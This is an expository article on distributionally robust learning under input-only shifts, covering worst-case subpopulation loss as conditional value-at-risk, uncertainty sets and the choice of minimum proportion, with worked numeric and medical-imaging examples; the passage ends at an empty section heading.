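# Distributionally robust learning when only the inputs or hidden subpopulations shift

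## The problem of unseen subpopulations and the ideas needed to state it

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) means choosing or judging a model by its worst expected loss over a set of probability distributions, instead of its expected loss under one. Researchers use it when they expect to use a model on data unlike its training data. In marginal DRO, only the distribution of the inputs may change, while the relation between inputs and labels stays as it was in training. A common version protects every subpopulation above some minimum size, including those that nobody has identified.

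The setting is supervised learning. A training sample holds n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an input, such as an X-ray image, and y its label, such as whether the patient has a collapsed lung. The pairs come from a distribution P. A model with parameters θ predicts the label from the input, and a loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) puts a number on how bad the prediction is: 0 for right and 1 for wrong, say, or the squared error. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way of training, picks the θ with the smallest average loss on the sample:

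(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

With enough data this average is close to the expected loss under P, so ERM makes sense if future cases also come from P. But a subpopulation counts in the average only in proportion to its size. If a group makes up 5% of the sample, lowering everyone else's loss by 0.01 reduces the average even if that group's loss rises by 0.18. If the group later makes up half or all of the cases, the same trade-off raises the average loss. Such a change in a group's share between training and use is a distribution shift.

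### A minority that nobody had labelled

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and other diseases in chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive film above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The dataset didn't record drains, so the radiologist labeled them in the test set. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four in five of the positive films showed a drain, so these easier cases largely determined the overall AUC.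 The patients without a drain most need detection, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

Much newer models have the same gap. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight large pretrained image encoders. With a simple linear classifier on top, these reached AUCs between 0.87 and 0.96 for pneumothorax overall. The best of them caught 97% of small pneumothoraces when a chest tube was in view, but none did better than random guessing on small ones without a tube. Retraining the encoders as well raised the detection rate without a tube to 72% for one model and 59% for another. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) compared six models trained on images paired with text, and five of them did better on films with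 drains. The sixth was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset, so its performance had little room to drop on films without drains.

A failure is easier to catch when it affects a group that is already labeled. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, broke down several models' answers by diagnosis and found two models that detected none of 432 pneumothoraces. Anyone who has the diagnoses can run that check, but nobody could run it for chest drains until someone had thought to consider them.

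### The worst case over a set of distributions

DRO replaces the single distribution P with a collection 𝒬 of distributions, the uncertainty set (many authors say "ambiguity set"), and solves a minimax problem:

minimize over θ: sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)]

Here E_Q is the expectation when the data come from Q, and "sup" is the largest value, or the limit the values approach if no Q attains it. The inner step finds the distribution in the set that gives a model its highest expected loss, and the outer step picks the model for which that loss is lowest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The method falls between two older approaches. Stochastic programming, the theory behind ERM, assumes the distribution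 is known and minimizes expected loss. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and guards against the worst value an uncertain quantity can take, which often leads to very cautious decisions.

If the minimax value is 0.3, the chosen model is guaranteed an expected loss of at most 0.3 under every distribution in 𝒬. The guarantee does not cover distributions outside 𝒬. DRO reduces to minimizing ordinary expected loss when 𝒬 contains only P, and to minimizing the loss on the worst possible data point when 𝒬 contains every distribution. The chosen model and its guarantee therefore depend on 𝒬, which has to specify both what may change and by how much.

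### Covariate shift, and when labels stay fixed

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors into the distribution of inputs, P_X, and the distribution of labels given inputs, P_{Y|X}. A covariate shift changes P_X but not P_{Y|X}, while a conditional shift is any change in P_{Y|X}.

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) points out that holding P_{Y|X} fixed is most plausible when human annotators produce the label from the input alone. If people decide from a photograph whether it shows a dog, the same photograph will get the same label, or the same spread of labels where annotators disagree, whatever other photographs are in the collection. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives a causal argument for a wider class of cases. If the input causes the label, there is no reason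 to expect the mechanism that produces the label to change when the inputs do. The paper's example is predicting splicing patterns from genomic sequences, which differ between species while the basic splicing mechanism is plausibly stable.

The argument fails when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its signs on a film. Suppose a faint shadow appears on 20% of films from sick patients and 10% of films from healthy ones. Where one patient in ten is sick, a film with the shadow belongs to a sick patient with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.09), or 18%. Where half the patients are sick, the probability is 67%. The same film therefore has a different label distribution in each population. This problem does not arise if the input completely determines the label, a special case that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions, because the film then has the same label at any prevalence.

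Hidden variables are the other common source of trouble. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting re-offending from the type of crime. Income and location also affect re-offending and may differ between groups, so two groups with the same recorded inputs can have different label distributions. According to *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), a hidden variable is harmless if it affects the label only through the inputs, but P_{Y|X} can shift if the variable causes both the inputs and the label. Shifts in P_{Y|X} are not rare in tables of social and economic data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found them to be the most prevalent kind in the five tabular datasets they studied.

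The chest films are in between. A drain is visible on the film, so a hospital with fewer drains has a different distribution of inputs. It is less certain that the distribution of labels given the film is the same. According to Kale and Bajwa, the labels in the public dataset come from radiology reports, written by radiologists who may have known more about the patient than the film shows.

### Subpopulations as components of a mixture

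It remains to say how far the inputs may shift. Duchi and colleagues write the training inputs as a mixture:

P_X = αQ₀ + (1−α)Q₁

Each input comes from Q₀ with probability α and from Q₁ otherwise, but no one observes which. Q₀ is the latent subpopulation, and both distributions are unknown. The analyst specifies only a minimum proportion α, and the uncertainty set contains every Q₀ that could be a component of P_X with proportion α or more.

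This set has a second description that is easier to compute with. The density ratio dQ₀/dP_X is the factor by which Q₀ raises or lowers the weight of each input. For α strictly between 0 and 1, Q₀ is in the set exactly when this ratio is at most 1/α everywhere, leaving aside inputs of probability zero. The proof takes two lines:

- If P_X = aQ₀ + (1−a)Q₁ with a ≥ α, then aQ₀ ≤ P_X, so dQ₀/dP_X ≤ 1/a ≤ 1/α.
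- If dQ₀/dP_X ≤ 1/α, then Q₁ = (P_X − αQ₀)/(1−α) is nonnegative with total mass 1, and P_X = αQ₀ + (1−α)Q₁.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the same equivalence for data of any kind.

Suppose the population is the films with pneumothorax, and 20% of them are undrained. At a clinic that sees only untreated patients, the undrained films have five times their training weight and the drained films have none. A minimum proportion α of 0.2 covers this clinic because it allows weights up to 1/0.2 = 5, but a minimum of 0.25 does not. At a clinic where half the cases are undrained, the ratios are 2.5 and 0.625, so any α up to 0.4 is enough. A subpopulation in this sense need not have a sharp border. Like the second clinic's, it may contain both kinds of film in proportions different from those in training.

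The uncertainty set contains only reweightings of the training distribution. No choice of α covers inputs absent from that distribution, because their density ratio is infinite.

### Conditional risk and the worst α fraction

With labels given inputs fixed, the expected loss on a subpopulation depends on one function of the input. The conditional risk is

μ(x) = E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | X = x],

the model's expected loss at x, averaged over the labels that can occur there. If the label at x is 1 in 30% of cases and the model predicts 0, the loss in any single case is 0 or 1, while the conditional risk is 0.3. (With one label per input, μ has to be estimated.) The expected loss on Q₀ is then the average of μ(X) over inputs from Q₀, and the worst-case subpopulation loss is the largest such average over all Q₀ in the set.

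The density-ratio weights must average 1 and none may exceed 1/α, so the worst choice puts weight 1/α on the fraction α of inputs with the highest conditional risk μ(X) and zero on the rest. The worst-case subpopulation loss is therefore the average of μ(X) over that fraction, which is the conditional value-at-risk of μ(X) at level α, CVaR_α(μ(X)). The term comes from finance, where it describes portfolio losses and many texts label this level 1−α.

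Suppose that ten equally likely inputs have these conditional risks:

1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8, 11

Their mean is 4. With α = 0.2, the worst fraction consists of two inputs, and the CVaR is (11 + 8)/2 = 9.5. With α = 0.25, it consists of two and a half inputs, so the 5 gets half weight and the CVaR is (11 + 8 + 2.5)/2.5 = 8.6. With α = 1, the CVaR is the mean.

For any random quantity W with a finite mean, CVaR also has a dual formula:

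CVaR_α(W) = inf over η of { η + E[(W − η)₊]/α }

Here (t)₊ means t if t is positive and 0 otherwise, "inf" is the smallest value over all real numbers η, and the expectation is over the training distribution. The formula comes from bounding the average of W under any Q₀ in the set. For any η, this average is at most η plus the average of (W − η)₊ under Q₀. Since the density ratio never exceeds 1/α, that second average is at most E[(W − η)₊]/α. So every η gives an upper bound on the loss of every protected subpopulation, and the infimum is the tightest of these bounds.

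The best η is the point where the worst α fraction begins. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and takes P(W > η)/α times as much off the second. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of the probability lies above η, and rises once less than α does. The turning point is the (1−α)-quantile of W. For the ten numbers with α = 0.25, it lies at 5:

| η | E[(W − η)₊]/α | Total |
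|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 9.2 |

With α = 0.2, every η from 5 to 8 gives the minimum value of 9.5, because exactly two of the ten numbers lie above any point between 5 and 8.

The formula replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search over one number. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used it to build a portfolio method that finds the quantile and minimizes the CVaR in a single calculation. A shortcut is to average every conditional risk at or above the quantile. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, state this shortcut with the condition that no probability mass sits exactly at the quantile. In the example with α = 0.25, a tenth of the population has a conditional risk of 5, exactly at the quantile. The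 shortcut includes that whole tenth in the average and gives 8 instead of the correct 8.6.

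## Specifying which variables may shift and how small a subpopulation may be

Anyone who builds a set of subpopulations has to decide which variables define a subpopulation and how small it may be. The variables are the core attributes Z. They may be all of the inputs, some of them, or metadata, meaning facts about each case that the model does not receive. Li and colleagues use the earlier mixture set with Z in place of X, so it contains every distribution Q_Z that could be a component of P_Z with proportion α or more. The worst-case subpopulation loss is then

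W_α = sup over Q_Z in the set of E_{Q_Z}[μ(Z)], where μ(Z) = E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | Z],

which is the CVaR of μ(Z) at level α. The conditional risk μ(Z) now averages over everything that Z leaves open. Each choice of Z therefore brings its own assumption: the distribution of all the other variables given Z stays as it was in training.

### All inputs, some inputs or metadata

With Z = X, only the distribution of labels given inputs has to stay the same. Li and colleagues chose this for models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from inputs that include demographics, genetic markers and medical history. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. They call the choice extra conservative and justify it by the need to dose every patient well, whatever their characteristics.

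It may be enough to let only some of the inputs shift. Duchi and colleagues give the example of image collections that come mostly from western Europe and the United States, when the model should work equally well elsewhere. They split the inputs into X = (X₁, X₂), where X₁ is the location and X₂ is the rest, and then treat X₁ as the input and the pair (X₂, Y) as the label. The worst-case loss becomes

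sup over Q₀ of E_{X₁∼Q₀}[ E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | X₁] ],

where Q₀ ranges over the subpopulations of P_{X₁} with proportion at least α. The inner expectation averages over the photographs and labels found at one location. This set is smaller than the one for all inputs, but its assumption is stronger. If people in one country start taking photographs with better cameras, the distribution of X₂ given X₁ changes, and the guarantee no longer holds even though the same photograph would still get the same label.

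Metadata can also serve as Z. For models that sort satellite images into 62 types of land use, Li and colleagues defined subpopulations by the location, region and cloud cover recorded with each image. For a language model, Z might include prompt length. Including variables in Z together matters because error can differ more across their combinations than across any one of them. In the warfarin data, the model's error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone, so a set that used only age would have averaged away much of the difference. When Z takes only a few values, the set reduces to a finite number of groups with shifting proportions.

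Adding a variable to Z can only enlarge the set. Reweighting locations by factors of at most 1/α also reweights photographs by factors of at most 1/α, with the same factor for all photographs from one location. The worst-case loss for locations therefore cannot exceed the worst-case loss for photographs.

The largest set in this family has Z = (X, Y). The input and label together determine the loss, so μ(x, y) = ℓ(θ; x, y), and the worst-case subpopulation loss is the CVaR of the loss itself. Duchi and colleagues write this joint set as every Q₀ with P = aQ₀ + (1−a)Q₁ and a ≥ α, where P, Q₀ and Q₁ are joint distributions of inputs and labels. Among cases with the same input, such a Q₀ can select those whose labels happened to give a high loss.

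The ten conditional risks from the earlier example show the progression. Suppose they belong to ten photographs, two from each of five locations, with risks (1, 11), (1, 8), (2, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3). Suppose also that the loss on each photograph is either zero or twice its conditional risk, with equal probability, depending on the label. With α = 0.2:

| Core attributes | What has to stay as in training | Worst-case loss |
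|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 4 |
| Location | Photographs and labels given location | 6 |
| Photograph | Labels given photograph | 9.5 |
| Photograph and label | Nothing | 14 |

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses "marginal CVaR" for the CVaR of the loss under the joint distribution, which is the last row of the table. Despite the similar name, marginal DRO corresponds to the row above it.

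Z can also contain the label without the full input. Error rates in the satellite data varied widely across land-use types, so Li and colleagues also evaluated the models with Z containing both the metadata and the label. The proportions of land-use types may then change, while the distribution of images given the type and metadata stays fixed. Worst-case losses rose markedly for all the models. Such a set suits problems in which the label causes the input, because the distribution of inputs given labels is then more stable than the distribution of labels given inputs.

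The choice of Z also determines which groups the guarantee covers. Suppose a group G, such as the patients of one clinic, makes up a share a ≥ α of the training population. By Bayes' rule, its distribution over Z has density ratio P(G | Z)/a, which is at most 1/α, so the set contains this distribution for any choice of Z. But W_α bounds the group's actual loss only if, given Z, membership in G does not change the expected loss. This always holds when Z = (X, Y), so the joint set covers every sufficiently large group, including groups defined by variables that nobody recorded. When Z = X, the set covers a group if the distribution of labels given the inputs is the same inside the group as outside it. When Z = X₁, the distribution of the other inputs given X₁ must also be the same.

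### Holding some attributes' distribution fixed

Some changes affect what people do without changing who is in the population. For example, a hospital might start ordering a blood test more often for the same kinds of patients. An uncertainty set that allows the joint distribution of age and test orders to shift models this poorly, because its worst subpopulation may contain older patients.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, define a set for this purpose. Split the core attributes into two parts, Z = (W, S). The distribution of W given S may shift, while S keeps its own distribution, and so does everything else given W and S. (Subbaswamy and colleagues write Z for S alone and 1−α for the minimum proportion.) The set contains every Q with Q_S = P_S and

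dQ_{W|S}/dP_{W|S} ≤ 1/α at every value of S.

The limit on size applies separately within each value of S. A subpopulation in this set takes a fraction α of the young patients, a fraction α of the old patients and so on, and chooses within each age by whether the doctor ordered the test. The worst-case loss is the average over S of a CVaR computed within each value of S, and its dual formula has a separate cutoff η(S) for each value:

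inf over functions η of E[ η(S) + (μ(W, S) − η(S))₊/α ]

For example, suppose that half of the patients are young and half are old, and that doctors order the test for 20% of each group. For young patients, the conditional risk is 1 without the test and 2 with it. For old patients, it is 4 without the test and 9 with it. The average loss is 3.1. With α = 0.5 and both attributes free to shift, the worst subpopulation is all the old patients, with a loss of 5 and a testing rate that is still 20%. With the age distribution fixed, the worst shift doubles the testing rate to 40% at each age, and the loss is 3.7. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw the same contrast in a real diagnostic model. With a proportion of 0.6, the worst shift in the inputs changed the age distribution substantially, while the worst shift in test ordering did not.

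Fixing the distribution of S always gives a smaller set than letting W and S shift together with the same α. If S keeps its distribution, the density ratio for the pair (W, S) equals the ratio for W given S, so the upper bound of 1/α also applies to the pair. When S is empty and W = X, the definition reduces to the ordinary input-only set.

Their main application was a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. W was whether clinicians had ordered a laboratory test, and S contained demographics and whether the patient had sepsis. Because S includes the label, the set allows shifts that go beyond the inputs. A test order is evidence of sepsis if clinicians test mostly the patients who turn out to have it, but not if they test everyone, so the distribution of labels given inputs changes with the ordering policy. Both W and S have to consist of inputs to keep the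 shift within the inputs.

Two conditions limit what such a set can represent. First, the data must contain variation in W at each value of S. If no young patient in the data had the test, reweighting cannot show how the model would perform on young patients who did. Second, a shift in W given S matches a real change of policy only if S contains the variables that influence both W and whatever W affects. If doctors order tests for patients who look ill, and S does not record how patients look, giving more weight to tested patients also gives more weight to sicker ones.

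With S = X and W = Y, the same definition fixes the distribution of inputs and lets only the distribution of labels given inputs shift, which is the opposite of an input-only set. The worst-case loss is then the average over inputs of the CVaR of the loss at each input. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* considers this quantity but does not adopt it. Computing it requires the true distribution of labels at each input, which is rarely available, and a mild tail at one input can offset a bad tail at another. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) handles covariate shift and ambiguous labels in one framework but keeps them as separate components, so that it can attribute errors to one or the other.

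### Limiting the shift by a divergence

Instead of a minimum proportion, the analyst can set a maximum distance from P_X. One measure of distance is the Rényi divergence of order q > 1:

D_q(Q‖P_X) = (1/(q−1)) log E[(dQ/dP_X)^q],

where the expectation is under P_X. It is 0 when Q = P_X and grows as the weights become more uneven. The uncertainty set is a ball, {Q : D_q(Q‖P_X) ≤ Δ}. For p with 1/p + 1/q = 1, Duchi and colleagues give the worst-case loss over this ball as

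inf over η of { η + e^{Δ/p} (E[(μ(X) − η)₊^p])^{1/p} }.

The formula has the same structure as the dual of CVaR, with an L^p norm in place of the mean, and has a similar derivation. For any η, the loss under Q is at most η plus the expectation of (dQ/dP_X)(μ(X) − η)₊. By Hölder's inequality, that expectation is at most the L^q norm of the density ratio times the L^p norm of (μ(X) − η)₊. The first norm is at most e^{Δ/p} for every Q in the ball.

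Duchi and colleagues set e^{Δ/p} equal to 1/α, which makes the result an upper bound on the worst-case subpopulation loss. This follows from the formula, because the L^p norm of a nonnegative quantity is at least its mean. It also follows from the sets, because a density ratio that is at most 1/α everywhere has an L^q norm of at most 1/α, so the ball contains every subpopulation of proportion α or more.

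The ball also contains many other distributions. With p = 2 and α = 0.2, the worst-case loss for the ten numbers is 11, compared with a CVaR of 9.5. This is the risk of the single worst input, which makes up 10% of the population. Putting all the weight on that input gives a density ratio of 10 there and 0 elsewhere. The L² norm of this ratio is √10, or about 3.2, which is below the limit of 5. In general, the ball contains every subpopulation of proportion α^p or more, which is 4% here. It also contains distributions that give very high weight to even smaller groups, as long as they mix in enough of the rest of the population, because nothing limits the density ratio at any one point.

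A smaller ball, with Δ = log(1/α), also contains every subpopulation of proportion α or more. The worst-case loss over this ball in the example is about 9.7. As q grows without limit, D_q approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, and the ball of radius log(1/α) becomes exactly the set of these subpopulations. Duchi and colleagues use the looser bound because they can estimate the resulting objective when each input has only one label.

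Some sets are based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. Duchi and colleagues mention versions in which a case may move to a nearby input but must keep its label. These sets can contain inputs that never occurred in training, but they require a sensible distance between inputs. The labels found at a given input can also change as cases move in from elsewhere.

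### Sets built around known target inputs

Every set so far starts from the training data alone. Sometimes the analyst also has unlabeled inputs from the place where the model will run. For example, a hospital has its own X-rays before anyone has read them. The input distribution is then no longer the main unknown.

Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, fix the inputs at the target distribution and take the worst case over the labels:

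minimize over P̂, maximize over P̌: E_{X∼P_test}[loss(P̂(· | X), P̌(· | X))]

Here P̂ gives the model's predicted label probabilities, and P̌ is a possible distribution of labels given inputs. P̌ must match chosen statistics of the training data, such as the average of each input variable within each class. Liu and Ziebart still assume covariate shift. They consider the worst case over labels because the training data contain little information about labels in regions with few training inputs.

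When the loss is the negative log of the probability given to the correct label, the solution has the form

P̂(y | x) ∝ exp( (p_train(x)/p_test(x)) θ·φ(x, y) ),

where φ(x, y) lists the statistics and θ their fitted coefficients. Where target inputs were rare in training, the ratio is close to 0 and the model gives every label nearly the same probability. With high-dimensional inputs this can happen almost everywhere, and the predictions then carry little information.

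Liu and Ziebart also describe the opposite extreme, in which P̌ must match statistics reweighted by p_test/p_train. The method is then equivalent to importance weighting, which multiplies each training loss by that ratio. The resulting model can make confident predictions everywhere, but a few training points with very large ratios may dominate it. Between the extremes, the analyst can choose a distribution over which the training statistics should hold. In a two-dimensional simulation with 100 points, the loss on target data fell as Liu and Ziebart widened this distribution, then rose when it reached the full target.

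Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, write a set that includes both extremes:

{p : p(x) = p_test(x) for all x, and |E_p[a(x)φ(x, y)] − τ| ≤ ε}, where τ = (1/n) Σᵢ b(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The weights satisfy a(x)p_test(x) = b(x)p_train(x), so the training average τ estimates the right target quantity. This equality can hold even when each distribution contains inputs that the other lacks. Setting b = 1 gives the cautious method, and setting a = 1 gives importance weighting. Segovia-Martín and colleagues suggest capping b at a constant C and lowering a to compensate. If an input is 20 times as common in the target as in training and C = 4, then b = 4 and a = 0.2. As a result, the training point does not dominate the fit, and the model makes a less confident prediction there.

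These methods control the average loss over one known target, so a minority within that target can still have a high loss. Setting a minimum subpopulation proportion addresses this problem.

Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let the distribution move around the target. They combine the target's inputs with the training distribution of labels given inputs, and call the result P_T°. Their set is the overlap of two balls:

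{Q : D₁(Q‖P) ≤ r₁ and D₂(Q‖P_T°) ≤ r₂}

The labels borrowed from training only determine the center of the target ball. Q may have a different distribution of labels given inputs as long as it stays within r₂ of that center, so the set is not limited to input shifts. If the analyst keeps only those Q with the training distribution of labels given inputs, only the input distribution can shift, and the constraints limit how far it may be from the training and target input distributions.

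When both distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, the problem is equivalent to one with a single ball. Its center is the training distribution with each point weighted in proportion to ϱ(x)^t, where ϱ is the density ratio of target to training inputs and t lies between 0 and 1. Before normalization, an input 16 times as common in the target as in training gets weight 1 at t = 0, weight 4 at t = 1/2 and weight 16 at t = 1, which is full importance weighting. The worst-case loss bounds the target loss only if the true target distribution lies in both balls. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar acknowledge that one cannot confirm this from unlabeled target data.

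### Shifts between recorded environments

A further set uses training data from several recorded environments, such as hospitals or days. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, studies linear regression and splits the squared error in environment e into the squared mean residual m_e(b)² and the residual variance σ_e²(b), where b holds the regression coefficients. The method solves

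minimize over b: Σ_e w_e σ_e²(b) + γ CVaR_α(m_e(b)²),

where w_e is the environment's share of the data and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance enters as an ordinary average, so an environment does not get more weight just because its data are noisy.

In Londschien's model, the shift is a vector v that each environment adds to the inputs, the label and the hidden variables. The guarantee covers every v in a union of ellipsoids whose shapes depend on the shifts seen in the worst α fraction of environments. The noise keeps its average training distribution. In one example, 90% of the data have shifts of size 1 in one direction and 10% have shifts of size 3 in another. Anchor regression, the older method, uses the average of m_e(b)² and needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shifts, but this larger γ also widens the protection in the common direction. The new method covers the rare shifts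 with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. Unlike reweighting the training data, setting γ above 1 also covers shifts larger than any in that data.

Even when v changes only the inputs, this is not an input-only set, because the same input has different expected labels in different environments. In the example, two hidden variables with variance 1 affect both the inputs and the label, and the inputs contain further noise of variance 1. The expected label at the input (x₁, x₂) is (x₁ + x₂ − v₁ − v₂)/2, which depends on v.

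### Choosing the minimum proportion

According to Li and colleagues, the choice of α should depend on how much robustness the application needs and how much data is available relative to the complexity of Z. They suggest basing α on the size of a proxy group. If a warfarin model has to work for patients of every race aged 50 or over, the analyst can find the rarest race group in that age range and use its share of the data as α, which is 5% in the warfarin dataset. The proxy group determines only the minimum size, so the model is still evaluated against all subpopulations at least that large, including ones unrelated to race or age. A policy can also determine α, for example by requiring that the model perform well on any fifth of the population.

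An analyst who knows something about a likely shift can use it to choose α. Subbaswamy and colleagues had data from two hospitals, where clinicians ordered the laboratory test for 11% and 23% of patients. If the rate rose by the same factor for every kind of patient, the density ratio would be at most 23/11, or about 2.1, and any α up to 0.48 would cover the change. But the worst-case subpopulation at that α need not have a testing rate of 23%, so Subbaswamy and colleagues tracked its testing rate as α fell, and it reached 23% at α = 0.39. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the worst-case estimate for that α. This supports this way of choosing α for one pair of similar hospitals in the same network, and it required knowing the second hospital's ordering rate.

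An analyst who cannot choose a minimum subpopulation size can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α for which a trained model's worst-case loss stays within that limit. This α serves as a certificate of the model's robustness.

A smaller α requires more data. In the warfarin dataset of 4,788 patients, the worst 5% contains only about 239. The error bounds in Duchi et al. and Li et al. both contain a factor of 1/α, so halving α doubles the bound. This factor multiplies the error in the estimated conditional risk because, in the worst case, all of that error falls within the tail.

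Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the variance of their estimate contains a factor of 1/α² and warn that small proportions may need large datasets. When the loss is bounded, however, the variance grows more slowly than 1/α² as α shrinks. The terms multiplied by this factor are zero outside the worst α fraction, so for a loss between 0 and B the variance is at most B²/α. By this measure, halving α requires about twice as much data, not four times. Estimating the conditional risk itself may still require a larger sample. Flexible models often smooth over small regions with high loss, and Subbaswamy and colleagues note that this can make the worst-case estimate too low, which is more dangerous than making it too high.

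Smaller groups keep some protection even when α is set too high. When losses are nonnegative, αW_α cannot decrease as α grows, because it sums the losses over a larger part of the tail. A subpopulation half as large as the chosen minimum can therefore have at most twice the worst-case loss. For the ten numbers, W_{0.2} = 9.5 implies that no tenth of the population has a loss above 19, and the true worst value is 11. Training with the wrong α is a separate problem because it can change which model is learned.

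### Averaging over several sizes

The analyst can also avoid choosing a single size. Li and colleagues define a multi-size average,

∫ W_α dλ(α),

where λ is a probability distribution over proportions between 0 and 1. It expresses how much each size matters. The simplest version gives weight t to one proportion α and weight 1−t to the whole population, for a loss of tW_α + (1−t)W₁. With t = 1/2 and α = 0.2, the ten numbers give (9.5 + 4)/2 = 6.75. This is the expected loss when half of the future cases come from the training population and half from its worst fifth. The density ratio is 3 on the worst fifth and 0.5 on everything else, so no input disappears from the population.

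If the analyst is unsure about λ too, the worst case over a class of such distributions gives a more general measure. These measures have a close link to the coherent risk measures of finance. A risk measure turns a random loss into one number, and it is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- A weighted average of two losses has a risk no higher than the same weighted average of their risks.
- A loss that is never higher than another has a risk no higher than the other's.
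- Adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to the risk.
- Multiplying the loss by a positive constant multiplies the risk by that constant.

Li and colleagues show that every worst case over multi-size averages is coherent and depends only on the distribution of μ(Z). They use a known result, the Kusuoka representation, to show that the converse also holds under a mild continuity condition if the probability space has no atoms, meaning that any event with positive probability contains a smaller one. Coherent measures of this kind are also worst-case expected losses over sets of reweighted distributions, so an analyst who picks a divergence and a radius may be choosing a set of weightings over subpopulation sizes without realizing it. For the ball with an L^p norm in its dual, Li and colleagues identify these weightings exactly, and they include arbitrarily small subpopulations.

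The equivalence fails for sets whose worst case depends on where the high losses occur. If the distribution of S is held fixed, two models with the same distribution of conditional risks can have different worst-case losses. One model may have high risks spread evenly over all ages, so that a change in test ordering can give them more weight, while the other has them only among the old, whose share of the population cannot grow.

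## How much pessimism the restriction removes

For the ten photographs with α = 0.2, the worst-case loss was 14 when photographs and labels could shift together and 9.5 when only the photographs could. Both values come from the dual formula for CVaR. The joint set puts the loss into the formula, and the input-only set puts in the conditional risk:

J_α = CVaR_α(ℓ) = inf over η of { η + E[(ℓ − η)₊]/α }

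I_α = CVaR_α(μ(X)) = inf over η of { η + E[(μ(X) − η)₊]/α }

Here ℓ is short for ℓ(θ; X, Y). The same formulas hold with core attributes Z in place of X.

### Why the joint value is never smaller

The formulas differ only in whether they average over labels before or after the cut at η. If the loss at an input is 0 or 10 with equal probability and η = 6, averaging first gives (5 − 6)₊ = 0. Cutting first gives 0 or 4, which average to 2, because the loss of 0 can no longer offset the loss of 10.

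Jensen's inequality makes this general. The function (t − η)₊ is convex in t, so at every input x

(μ(x) − η)₊ = (E[ℓ | X = x] − η)₊ ≤ E[(ℓ − η)₊ | X = x].

If we average both sides over the inputs, divide by α and add η, the left side becomes the expression inside I_α and the right side becomes the one inside J_α. The inequality holds for every η, so I_α ≤ J_α. This agrees with the earlier observation that adding a variable, here the label, can only enlarge the set.

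The gap has an upper limit too. Since (ℓ − η)₊ is at most (μ(X) − η)₊ + (ℓ − μ(X))₊, and the average of the last term is half the average of |ℓ − μ(X)|,

J_α − I_α ≤ E|ℓ − μ(X)| / (2α).

The numerator measures how far the loss typically lies from its expected value at the same input. Restricting the shift to inputs can therefore remove a lot of pessimism only when labels are noisy or α is small. For the photographs, the limit is 4/0.4 = 10 and the actual gap is 4.5.

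### When the two values are equal

The joint and restricted values agree when the inputs determine the labels, because the loss then equals the conditional risk. They can also agree when labels are random. With α = 1, both sets contain only the training distribution, so both values equal the average loss, however noisy the labels. Duchi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the joint value is greater unless the inputs determine the labels.

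The exact condition is that some worst joint reweighting depends on the input alone. To see this, write J_α as the largest value of E[L(X, Y) ℓ] over weights L that lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. If some maximizing L depends only on X, the input-only set contains it as well, so I_α is at least J_α and the two are equal. Conversely, if the values are equal, the weights that attain I_α also attain J_α, and those weights depend only on the input. (The maximum exists whenever the loss has a finite mean and α is positive.)

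Suppose two inputs are equally likely. The loss is 0 or 1 at the first and 5 or 7 at the second, each with equal probability. With α = 0.5, the worst half of the cases is the second input with either label, so the joint and input-only values are both 6 even though the labels are random. With α = 0.25, the joint value rises to 7 because the joint set can keep only the cases with a loss of 7, while the input-only value is still 6. When no probability sits exactly at the cutoff, the two values are equal only if the possible losses at each input are all above the cutoff or all below it, leaving aside inputs of probability zero.

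### Two models that the sets rank in opposite order

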